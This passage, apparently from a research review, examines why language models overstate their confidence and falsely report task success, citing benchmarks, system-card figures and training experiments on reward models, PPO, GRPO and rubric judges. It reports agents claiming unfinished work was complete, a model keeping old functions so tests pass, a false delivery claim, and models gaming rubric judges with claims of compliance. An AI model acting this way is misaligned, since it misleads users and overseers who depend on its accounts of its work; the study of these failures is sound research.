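| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own software | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

Across all nine systems in the study, agents falsely reported success in 74 (51%) of the 146 failed attempts after which they made a claim. They falsely reported failure after only 2 (1%) of 175 successful attempts. The two rates would be similar if agents were equally likely to err in either direction.

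The rules of the test could produce much of this difference, so it is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. An agent that sees it has failed can keep trying until it runs out of time or actions, and then it makes no claim, as happened in most failed attempts. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded stops and says so, which makes false successes more likely to be counted than recognised failures, even if every agent is honest. The agents also had to judge the result from camera images and sensor readings, where a mug beside a hook can look much like a mug on it.

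Astra's results are encouraging because it made a claim after most of its failures and was usually right. Better perception could explain this as easily as greater honesty. Astra also ran in different software from the other models, which may explain part of the result.

### What agents leave out until someone asks

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts and then reported that they had finished. They almost never volunteered doubts about the quality of their work. When they did report a failure, they tended to attribute it to something outside their control. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions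 but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility.

When Greenblatt asked these models whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted the problem at once. Another agent ran a setup script that failed with error messages, reported that the job was done, and acknowledged the errors only when questioned. The models had access to the relevant information in such cases, so missing information can't explain their original reports. But a model may have checked the record only after being asked. The essay also mentions a model that took a request to look for problems as a hint that one existed. To tell whether these admissions show that the models already knew about the faults, we would need to know how often models admit to the same faults after doing the work properly.

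Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded models for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to check. The evidence is Greenblatt's own experience, and Greenblatt says it is often unclear whether a model was misbehaving or simply not capable enough. Greenblatt also gave the models unusually long and difficult jobs with little supervision, and expects these problems to be much less common in ordinary programming. They are at least common enough to notice in real use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, though this is not the share of sessions that contained one.

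AI companies have begun to track the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on false claims of completion in their cards, and OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned coding behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6. The blog Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

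That is a large improvement, but in OverclaimBench the same model, Fable 5, falsely claimed a complete review in 73.6% of the reviews it left incomplete. Problems are easier to notice in Anthropic's test, where a failed test produces an error message, than in OverclaimBench, where an unread file leaves no trace unless the agent compares its work with the list of files. An honest but careless model would therefore do better on Anthropic's test. So would a model trained to avoid the kinds of dishonesty that its developers measure. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 reports a decline on a related problem. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert things it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to.

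### What could connect these errors to reward

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have caused the false claims. A grader that can't check the work may give a higher score to a report that claims the work is complete than to one that admits a gap, so the model learns to exaggerate. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have taught the model to distinguish doing the work from saying it was done, and the false claims would appear only when the work became tedious. In the second case, no grader rewarded a false claim, and a developer could fix the problem by adding harder tasks without changing the grading rule.

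The most direct evidence for the first explanation comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues report that the company blamed its earlier model o3's false claims about what it had done on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Perhaps the effect of training on impossible tasks did not carry over to tedious ones, or other parts of training kept rewarding the appearance of success.

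None of these studies varied the training reward. They can measure overconfidence and rule out some explanations based on honest error. But they compare finished models that differ in size, data, software and much else, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence a different reward would have prevented.

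## Does rewarding approval raise a model's stated confidence?

Rewarding approval can cause overconfidence only if judges give higher scores to answers that sound confident, training on those scores raises the model's stated confidence, and its accuracy does not rise by as much. Most judges that researchers have tested favour confident answers, but training on their scores has raised stated confidence in some experiments and not in others.

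### Do judges favour confident answers?

In 2024, Leng and colleagues tested this by attaching different confidence figures to the same answer. They used RewardBench, which pairs each question with a better and a worse answer. They added a prompt requesting confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and ended each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 9". High figures were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3.

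The table shows how three models scored these answers. ArmoRM and the Llama reward model are ordinary reward models. Tulu-2-DPO is a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Researchers can still calculate a score from the language model's probabilities.

| Model | Picks the better answer when neither has a figure | Prefers high confidence on the same better answer | Prefers high confidence on the same worse answer | Picks the better answer when it has the low figure and the worse one has the high figure |
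|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 41% |
| Llama reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 48% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 75% | 60% | 59% | 64% |

High confidence in a good answer may deserve a higher score, so the results for worse answers matter more. For these, ArmoRM and the Llama reward model still scored high confidence above low confidence about nine times out of ten. The effect was strong enough that ArmoRM usually scored a worse answer above a better one if the worse answer stated higher confidence. Tulu-2-DPO had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

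Explicit confidence figures are rare in reward models' training data, so this could have been a quirk of an unfamiliar format. But in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias with ordinary wording. They tested five reward models, most of them newer and one the leader on an updated version of RewardBench, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The bias is now common enough that *BiasReducer* (2026) includes confidence as a standard category in a test of reward models.

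Reward models may have learned from people to favor confident answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were.

Not every judge has this bias, though. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined answers about images that OpenAI's GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Some of these hedges, such as "suggests", may just be careful ways to describe a picture, and better answers may hedge more for good reasons. But the paper also found that judges can favour wordier, more hedged answers even when the content about the image stays the same. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge rewards confidence without testing it.

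### What happens to confidence during training?

Leng and colleagues also compared two pairs of existing models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training. The preference-trained models mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the other models' stated confidence varied widely.

A judge's bias could explain this, but so could other effects of preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one, called preference collapse. A model that learns to produce the answers people prefer may start to ignore other answers that could be correct, and so become more certain even if no judge rewards certainty.

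*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model flagged a smaller share of its own errors after DPO, which could have either cause. When it checked its work, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, 44.7% after one version of DPO, and 46.3% after another. The paper suggests several explanations but doesn't test them. The trained models also made fewer errors, so the ones that remained may have been harder to notice.

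Leng and colleagues' own training runs are more informative because they all started from the same version of Llama3-8B. All of them used proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common reinforcement learning algorithm. In one run, no prompts included a request for the model's confidence. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a confidence figure, and the original reward model scored the whole response, including that figure. Two more runs included the same requests but used repaired rewards, called PPO-M and PPO-C.

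The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA when the model answered without reasoning first. Average confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| PPO, never asked for confidence | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 93.7% | 0.58 |
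| PPO, original reward model scored confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 89.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 81.6% | 0.58 |

When the original reward model scored the confidence figures, the model being trained seems to have learned to give the highest figure almost every time. On two other benchmarks, its AUROC was exactly 0.50 and its accuracy and ECE added up to 100%, as we would expect from a model that always states complete confidence. All four trained models had gone through preference training and were about equally accurate, so preference collapse can't easily explain why only one became so certain.

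This is close to the comparison that the definition of motivated overconfidence requires. The model was about 22 points overconfident with the original reward model and at most 12 points with the repaired one, so the difference in reward accounts for roughly 10 points or more. However, the repaired reward model isn't neutral, because it rewards low confidence on poor answers. Compared with the run in which the model was never asked for its confidence, overconfidence increased by at least 5 points.

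Preference training did much less harm when it didn't involve confidence figures. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are more mixed. Across two models, six benchmarks and two ways of answering, expected calibration error rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. For Llama3-8B, it fell in 9 of 12.

Rewarding confidence also had a smaller effect on the other model, Mistral-7B. Its training used a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, which should limit the increase, but it also used a lower learning rate and a different reward model.

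Accuracy sometimes rose faster than confidence. When Llama3-8B reasoned through school maths problems, training with a reward for confidence raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and cut ECE from 44 points to 26. The model was almost completely confident before training, so its confidence had little room to rise. On questions about law, medicine and other professions, which it answered without reasoning, accuracy rose only from 48% to 50%, and ECE grew from 43 points to 50. So a reward for confidence seems to worsen calibration most on tasks where training doesn't improve accuracy much.

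### How the two repairs work

PPO-M retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues made a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of both answers in each pair, then trained the reward model to minimise

−log σ(*R*(better, high) − *R*(better, low)) − log σ(*R*(worse, low) − *R*(worse, high))

Here *R* is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when high stated confidence earns a higher score than low confidence on the better answer and a lower score on the worse one. After this training, the Llama reward model scored high confidence above low confidence on only 38% of worse answers, down from 94%. It was still about as accurate at identifying the better answer when neither answer included a confidence figure.

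PPO-C keeps the original reward model but hides the confidence figure from it. The reward model scores the rest of the answer, and a formula then adjusts that score:

reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average) × (*s* − 0.5)

where *r* is the score without the figure, the average is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 5 with full confidence and 1 with none. An answer that scores 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with none.

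Both repairs improved calibration. On the maths problems with reasoning, training with the original reward model gave an ECE of 25.5 points and an accuracy of 74.3%. Training on the same prompts with PPO-M gave an ECE of 19.1 points and an accuracy of 77.0%, and PPO-C reduced ECE to 15.5 points. Neither did much harm to the model's performance in ordinary conversation. A version of PPO-M for DPO cut Mistral-7B's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 17.7 points to 5.1, although further ordinary DPO on the same data also cut it, to 11.6.

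Neither method needs the correct answers. This makes them easy to apply, but a model can get more reward by being confident in a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly. In PPO-C, the reward is linear in confidence, so the model gets the most reward by stating 10 if its answer is likely to score above average and 0 if it isn't. Longer training could therefore push stated confidence to the extremes.

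In the table above, the repairs mainly lowered the model's confidence. They did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it was before PPO. We would expect this if the repairs removed a reward for confidence but gave the model no new information about its abilities.

### Why a biased judge may have no effect

A reward model can prefer confident answers without making the model it trains more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to be biased against hedging. They repeated each setting four times with different random seeds. When they used the reward model alone, Llama's confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

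The model became overconfident only when Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty of 4 or 8 units of reward per 100 tokens. Its answers got shorter, but its stated confidence rose and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers' explanation is that once longer answers no longer increased the reward, training put more pressure on other features that the reward model scored highly, including confidence.

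Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, help to explain why the reward model's bias wasn't enough. They studied how preference training affects a model's tendency to agree with users, and proved that the direction of the change depends on how agreement and reward vary together in the starting model's outputs. The same reasoning applies to confidence. For a small amount of training,

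change in average confidence ≈ covariance of confidence and reward / β

where β is the penalty weight from the earlier formula. The covariance is positive if the model's more confident outputs tend to earn more reward.

Suppose a judge gives one extra unit of reward for confidence when two answers are otherwise identical, but the model's confident answers usually leave out an explanation worth 1.5 units. Confident answers then earn half a unit less on average, and training makes the model less confident. If a length penalty outweighs the reward for the explanation, confident answers earn more, and training makes the model more confident. Something like this may have happened in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Tests that compare otherwise identical answers can't predict how training will change confidence unless we also know how else the model's confident and hesitant answers differ.

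### When judges accept claims about the work

Developers increasingly train models on open-ended work, where a judge may have to decide whether an answer does what the model claims it does. One approach gives the judge a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train models on science questions. In their baseline, the model first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the judge.

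During reinforcement learning, the baseline model increasingly claimed that its answers met the requirements. By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its responses. For example, when asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model described one it hadn't given, declared that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and said that it met the rubric. The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to a competing model's answer that included formulas.

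Wang and colleagues then had the judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Some of this fall may reflect stricter grading in general, because the judge now also had to quote evidence for each point. The competing model's score barely changed, but very few of its responses had been flagged and regraded, so it doesn't show how much of the baseline's fall came from stricter grading.

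These claims resemble the false reports in OverclaimBench, and here they became more common as training rewarded them. But the reward was not enough to produce them. The competing model trained with the same judge and rubrics, and the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its responses. It had started by writing its own answers and learning to match the larger model's word probabilities at each point, rather than by imitating the larger model's complete answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the baseline picked up claims of compliance by imitation, and that reinforcement learning then made them more common. This fits the earlier formula, in which reward can only amplify what the starting model already does.

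Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem. In that run, the baseline learned to write outlines. For instance, it would write a note to provide a numerical example but never provide one. The judge gave credit for these outlines too.

Judges also have trouble with computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 recordings of agents, which people had labelled as successes or failures. The judges wrongly accepted three failed attempts for every success they wrongly rejected. Even among the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one.

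Part of the reason seems to be that judges rely more on the agent's text than on the screen. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agents' thoughts and actions, judges changed 22.7% of their verdicts and became 7.2 points less accurate. Using different screenshots changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge would. Sun and colleagues conclude that a confident closing claim can fool a judge, which is plausible, but the text they removed also included the record of the agent's actions. Removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so judges got much of their useful information from the actions.

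The study tested judges but did not measure how training on their verdicts affects an agent. An agent trained on those verdicts would sometimes earn full reward for a failed attempt, and this would happen more often if it claimed to have succeeded.

A reward can also ignore false claims without favouring them. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment, built by an AI agent, in which a model had to deliver audio clips. In two attempts, the model tried to deliver the clips without permission and the software rejected the delivery. The model admitted the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips. In both attempts it later got permission, completed the delivery and earned full reward, because the checking program looked only at the final result. Equal rewards do not push training towards either reply. This single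 case shows how a false claim can survive training, but not how training could teach a model to make one.

### When a model rewards itself

Some developers avoid outside judges by having a model reward its own answers, giving more reward to those it is confident in. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found that this gives too much reward to confident mistakes. Training then makes the model more confident in them, which raises their reward again.

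Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%, and the reward for each answer equals its probability. With β = 0.2, the earlier formula raises the 60% to 80%. A second round of training, starting from 80%, raises it to 99%. This is harmless if the favoured answer is right, but if it's wrong, the model becomes almost certain of a mistake without receiving any new evidence.

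This kind of reward could distort the model's beliefs as well as its reports, because it directly changes the probabilities of the answers. Tan and colleagues reduced the problem by combining the judgments of several models, so that the reward depended less on the confidence of the model being trained.

### Post-training doesn't always increase optimism

The strongest evidence against a general upward push comes from Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, business and similar subjects, and asked models for the probability of success and the probability of failure in separate prompts. These should add up to 100%, so they defined

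skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

and called a positive skew optimistic. In one scenario, a student is preparing for an exam. GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, for a skew of −8. Its average over all the scenarios was +10. Of the 16 finished models in the main test, 14 had a positive skew, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative one.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after post-training, which is all the training after a model learns to predict text. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that were in a usable format before post-training.

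| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Change | Usable answers before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
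| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | at least 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

Skew fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. The Mistral result is close to useless because so few of the earlier answers were usable. The missing answers are less of a problem for Llama, since the two models with nearly complete data had the largest increases in that family.

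The measure is a bigger problem. The skew stays the same if success and failure are swapped in the formula, so a model that gives high probabilities to whatever the question mentions will look optimistic. In a smaller test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave success an average probability of 49.8% and failure 56.4%. Its skew of about +6 counts as optimistic, although it rated failure as more likely. Cho and Koshiyama recognise that inflating both figures can produce a positive skew, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini. The changes in the table could therefore reflect a different tendency to give high probabilities to either outcome, rather than a change in optimism about success.

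The scenarios are also about other people, not the model's own work. Rewriting them to be about "you" or a friend changed the skew by less than 2 points in the two models tested, but the questions were still about someone's exam or business. The sign of the bias also depended on the question. When Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting, six had a negative skew.

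These results still make it hard to argue that post-training pushes every model's probabilities in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this. Shapira and colleagues' result allows changes in either direction, so it is consistent with both families. To use it as an explanation, researchers would need to measure how confidence and reward vary together before training and then predict which way each model's probabilities will move.

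### How far the evidence establishes a cause

Comparisons of models before and after post-training are weak evidence about reward, because post-training changes the data, the format and the model's abilities at once. Leng and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. They kept the starting model and prompts the same, changed how the reward treated confidence, and found a large change in the model's stated confidence. An appearance reward can therefore cause motivated overconfidence, at least when training asks for confidence figures and a biased reward model scores them.

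It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Leng and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and their clearest result came from only one. Lamparth and colleagues found that a biased reward model didn't increase stated confidence until they added a length penalty, which also made the model less accurate. Their experiment shows that a change in reward can cause overconfidence even when the reward for confidence itself stays the same.

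We also don't know whether Llama3-8B came to believe its inflated figures. It stated complete confidence in nearly every answer, which looks more like a habit than a judgment about each one. If it was a habit, training inflated the model's reports rather than its beliefs. But a model that could no longer recognise doubtful answers would state the same figures.

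## Does rewarding only correct answers also produce overconfidence?

Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward looking confident, but in some experiments it still makes models overconfident, mostly on tasks unlike the training tasks. Rewards for looking confident therefore can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

### Why the reward is indifferent to confidence

Suppose a model writes an answer *a* and then a confidence figure *c*. Only the answer affects the reward, so

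expected reward = Σ *P*(*a*) *P*(*c* | *a*) *R*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*a*) *R*(*a*)

The first sum covers every pair of answer and confidence figure, and the second covers the answers alone. The confidence figures drop out because the probabilities of the figures that could follow an answer add up to 1, so the model gets the same reward for an answer whether it states 10% or 99% confidence.

Average confidence can still rise, because confident attempts may be right more often. In an earlier example, half of a model's attempts at a problem were right, and its confidence averaged 81% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. With β = 1, a correctness-only reward raises accuracy from 50% to 73% but average confidence only from 75% to 78%, so overconfidence falls from 25 points to 5.

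Confidence rises 12% as much as accuracy here because the two averages are 12 points apart. They can't be more than 100 points apart, so confidence can't rise more than accuracy does. Ideal training with this reward therefore can't increase overconfidence on the training problems. If overconfidence does increase, either the test problems differ from the training problems or the actual training wasn't ideal.

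### What happens to confidence in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness-only reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked the model for its confidence only when they tested it, so its stated confidence could not have affected its reward during training.

| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC |
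|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Before | 39.7% | 53 points | 93% | 0.54 |
| Same kind as in training | After | 63.0% | 37 points | 100% | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Before | 53.3% | 40 points | 93% | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | After | 53.9% | 46 points | 100% | 0.50 |

After training, the model's scores match what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. On the familiar questions, accuracy rose enough that overconfidence fell. On the other questions, accuracy hardly changed and overconfidence grew by about 6 points or more. That is similar to the smaller of the increases Leng and colleagues found when a reward model scored the confidence figures, although the two experiments used different models. Damani and colleagues also started from a model that had only learned to predict text, so some of the change may come from learning to answer questions at all.

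In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and reported that its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. Their measure of overconfidence, positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These two figures match the paper's results for token probabilities, averaged over five sets of maths problems. The results for stated confidence differ.

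| Kind of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.80 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.53 |

Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by less after training, because accuracy improved. The evidence that token probabilities became more overconfident is mixed. The reported PCE is larger than the ECE after training, which is impossible under the paper's formula. Ma and colleagues probably averaged PCE over only the overconfident bins, in which case it can rise while the total error falls. Both kinds of confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is clearer evidence of harm.

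Wang, Lou and colleagues (*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, 2026) found the same decline in discrimination when they trained two maths models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to its own text, and compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. As accuracy rose, the AUROC fell steadily. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, the larger model ended at 0.54, which means perplexity barely distinguished its right solutions from its wrong ones.

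### Guessing costs nothing

If only correct answers are rewarded, a model that says "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess might earn 1. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes. They also found that most popular benchmarks grade this way. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering almost every question, although it got more than three-quarters of them wrong.

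A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* and the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile at any confidence above zero, even 1%. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points raise that threshold to 50%, 75% and 90%.

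To test whether models would respond to such penalties, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions, each with scoring rules equivalent to one of these penalties. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Some of the overconfidence was therefore informational, because a second attempt supplied evidence that the model didn't have, or didn't use, the first time.

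The test used finished models, so it can't show that correctness-only rewards made them guess. These rewards clearly create an incentive to guess, though, and it counts as a motive in the sense used here, because "I don't know" is a low self-assessment and gets less reward on average than an answer. Damani and colleagues argue that a correctness-only reward encourages overconfident guessing, but the incentive doesn't extend to the stated confidence, since a guess marked 20% gets the same reward as the same guess marked 95%.

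Guessing can still cause overconfidence indirectly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 90% of them right. Training then teaches it to answer the other 40 as well, and it gets 20% of those right. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 62%. If it still states 90% confidence each time, it is now overconfident by 28 percentage points, even though training never rewarded it for stating higher confidence.

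### Probability gathers on a few answers

Ma and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that the best way to maximise a correctness-only reward is to put all the probability on one correct response, which makes the model nearly certain of what it will write. It will probably stay nearly certain on similar questions, even when its answer is wrong.

The argument is too strong as stated, since a model that splits its probability between two correct responses also earns full reward. In practice, training can still narrow a model's range of responses, because a response that succeeds becomes more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. This would explain why confidence was less of a problem on Damani and colleagues' training task than on other tasks. Training on a question can make the model both more certain and more accurate on it, but on unfamiliar questions the model may become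 more certain without becoming more accurate.

The same narrowing could affect the confidence figures. Suppose a model states 100% confidence in 70% of cases and 75% in the rest, for an average of 92.5%. If training reinforces whatever the model already does most often, it will state 100% every time. A model that usually stated 50% should then settle on 50%, so researchers could test this explanation by training models that start with different usual figures.

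Ma and colleagues also claim that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration, because training that favours right answers also favours the confident wording that tends to accompany them. But their proof assumes a fixed accuracy for confidence to match. In the example at the start of this section, confidence rose a little and accuracy rose a lot, so calibration improved.

Ma and colleagues' fix has the model write its answer and then its confidence, and rewards the two separately. The reward for correctness trains only the answer's tokens, and the reward for matching actual results trains only the confidence figure. This reduced the average ECE to 0.128 without lowering accuracy. Without the separation, ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, so the separation helps, even if the proof doesn't fully explain why. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that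 on programming tasks, even with this fix, the stated confidence figures still clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues give a different reason for the loss of discrimination. They show that GRPO in effect optimizes for a larger total gap between the scores of right and wrong responses. A response scores higher the more predictable it is to the model. The total gap can grow while the ranking gets worse. Suppose two right responses score 2 and 0.5 higher than their wrong counterparts. If training changes these gaps to 4 and −0.5, the total rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but the second right response now scores lower than its wrong counterpart.

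Their fix gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order and less to pairs that are already far apart. It also ignores right answers that are very implausible under the starting model, which are probably lucky, and wrong answers that are very plausible under it, which may contain only a small slip. On the 2025 competition problems, the larger model's AUROC was 0.79 with this method, compared with 0.54 with GRPO, and its accuracy was similar or better. The proof shows that GRPO doesn't guarantee good discrimination, but not that discrimination has to decline, so the evidence for a decline comes mostly from the experiments.

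### A bias in the training algorithm

The standard version of GRPO also divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this step can bias a model's probabilities even when the reward favours honest ones. They trained models to predict partly random yes-or-no outcomes using a proper scoring rule, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

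Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model predicts 70% half the time and 90% the other half. The table shows how much more reward a prediction of 90% gets than one of 70%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | +0.25 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +2 | −2 | +0.8 |

The original reward favours the honest 70% because it heavily penalizes a prediction of 90% when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all wins and losses the same size. The 90% prediction wins 70% of the time, so training reinforces it.

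Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO in a simulation with known probabilities. It drove predictions to 99% for events more likely than not and to 1% for the others. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, and it fell to 0.002 when they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same.

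This error exaggerates the chance of failure as readily as the chance of success, so it isn't wishful. It also doesn't come from a lack of information, because the models saw the same data and changing the algorithm was enough to fix it. If a model learned to predict its own success this way, it would become certain of success on tasks it usually completes and of failure on tasks it usually fails. That wouldn't explain the optimism of GPT-5.2-Codex, which failed most of its tasks.

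The bias also can't directly explain the rise in confidence under a correctness-only reward. When every reward is 0 or 1, the division treats all right answers to a question alike, so it doesn't favor confident ones over hesitant ones. Wang and colleagues left out the division and still saw discrimination decline. The bias matters more when developers reward models for accurate probabilities, because a poor choice of algorithm can undo the benefit of a good scoring rule.

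### When a false claim of success can also pay

Automatic checks often can't confirm every claim a model makes. A test can prove a program faulty, but passing tests doesn't prove it correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a reward accepts a claim of correctness without proof. The models in the study reviewed short Python programs, half of them faulty. They hadn't written the programs, but their choice resembles the one an agent faces when it reports on its own work.

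A model could call a program correct and receive a guaranteed reward *b*, or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed. The second choice earned *r* if a checker confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. For example, one program should have computed *a* + (*n* − 1)*d* but used *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. With *a* = 1, *n* = 5 and *d* = 2, it returned 7 instead of 9, so a model that submitted that input would have earned *r*.

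On a faulty program, the false claim always earns *b*. If the model finds a valid input with probability *p*, an honest report earns *pr* on average. Honesty therefore pays better when

*pr*/*b* > 1

One of the models, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, started with *p* = 0.735. With *b* = 0.3, honest reports earned more reward when *r* was above about 0.41.

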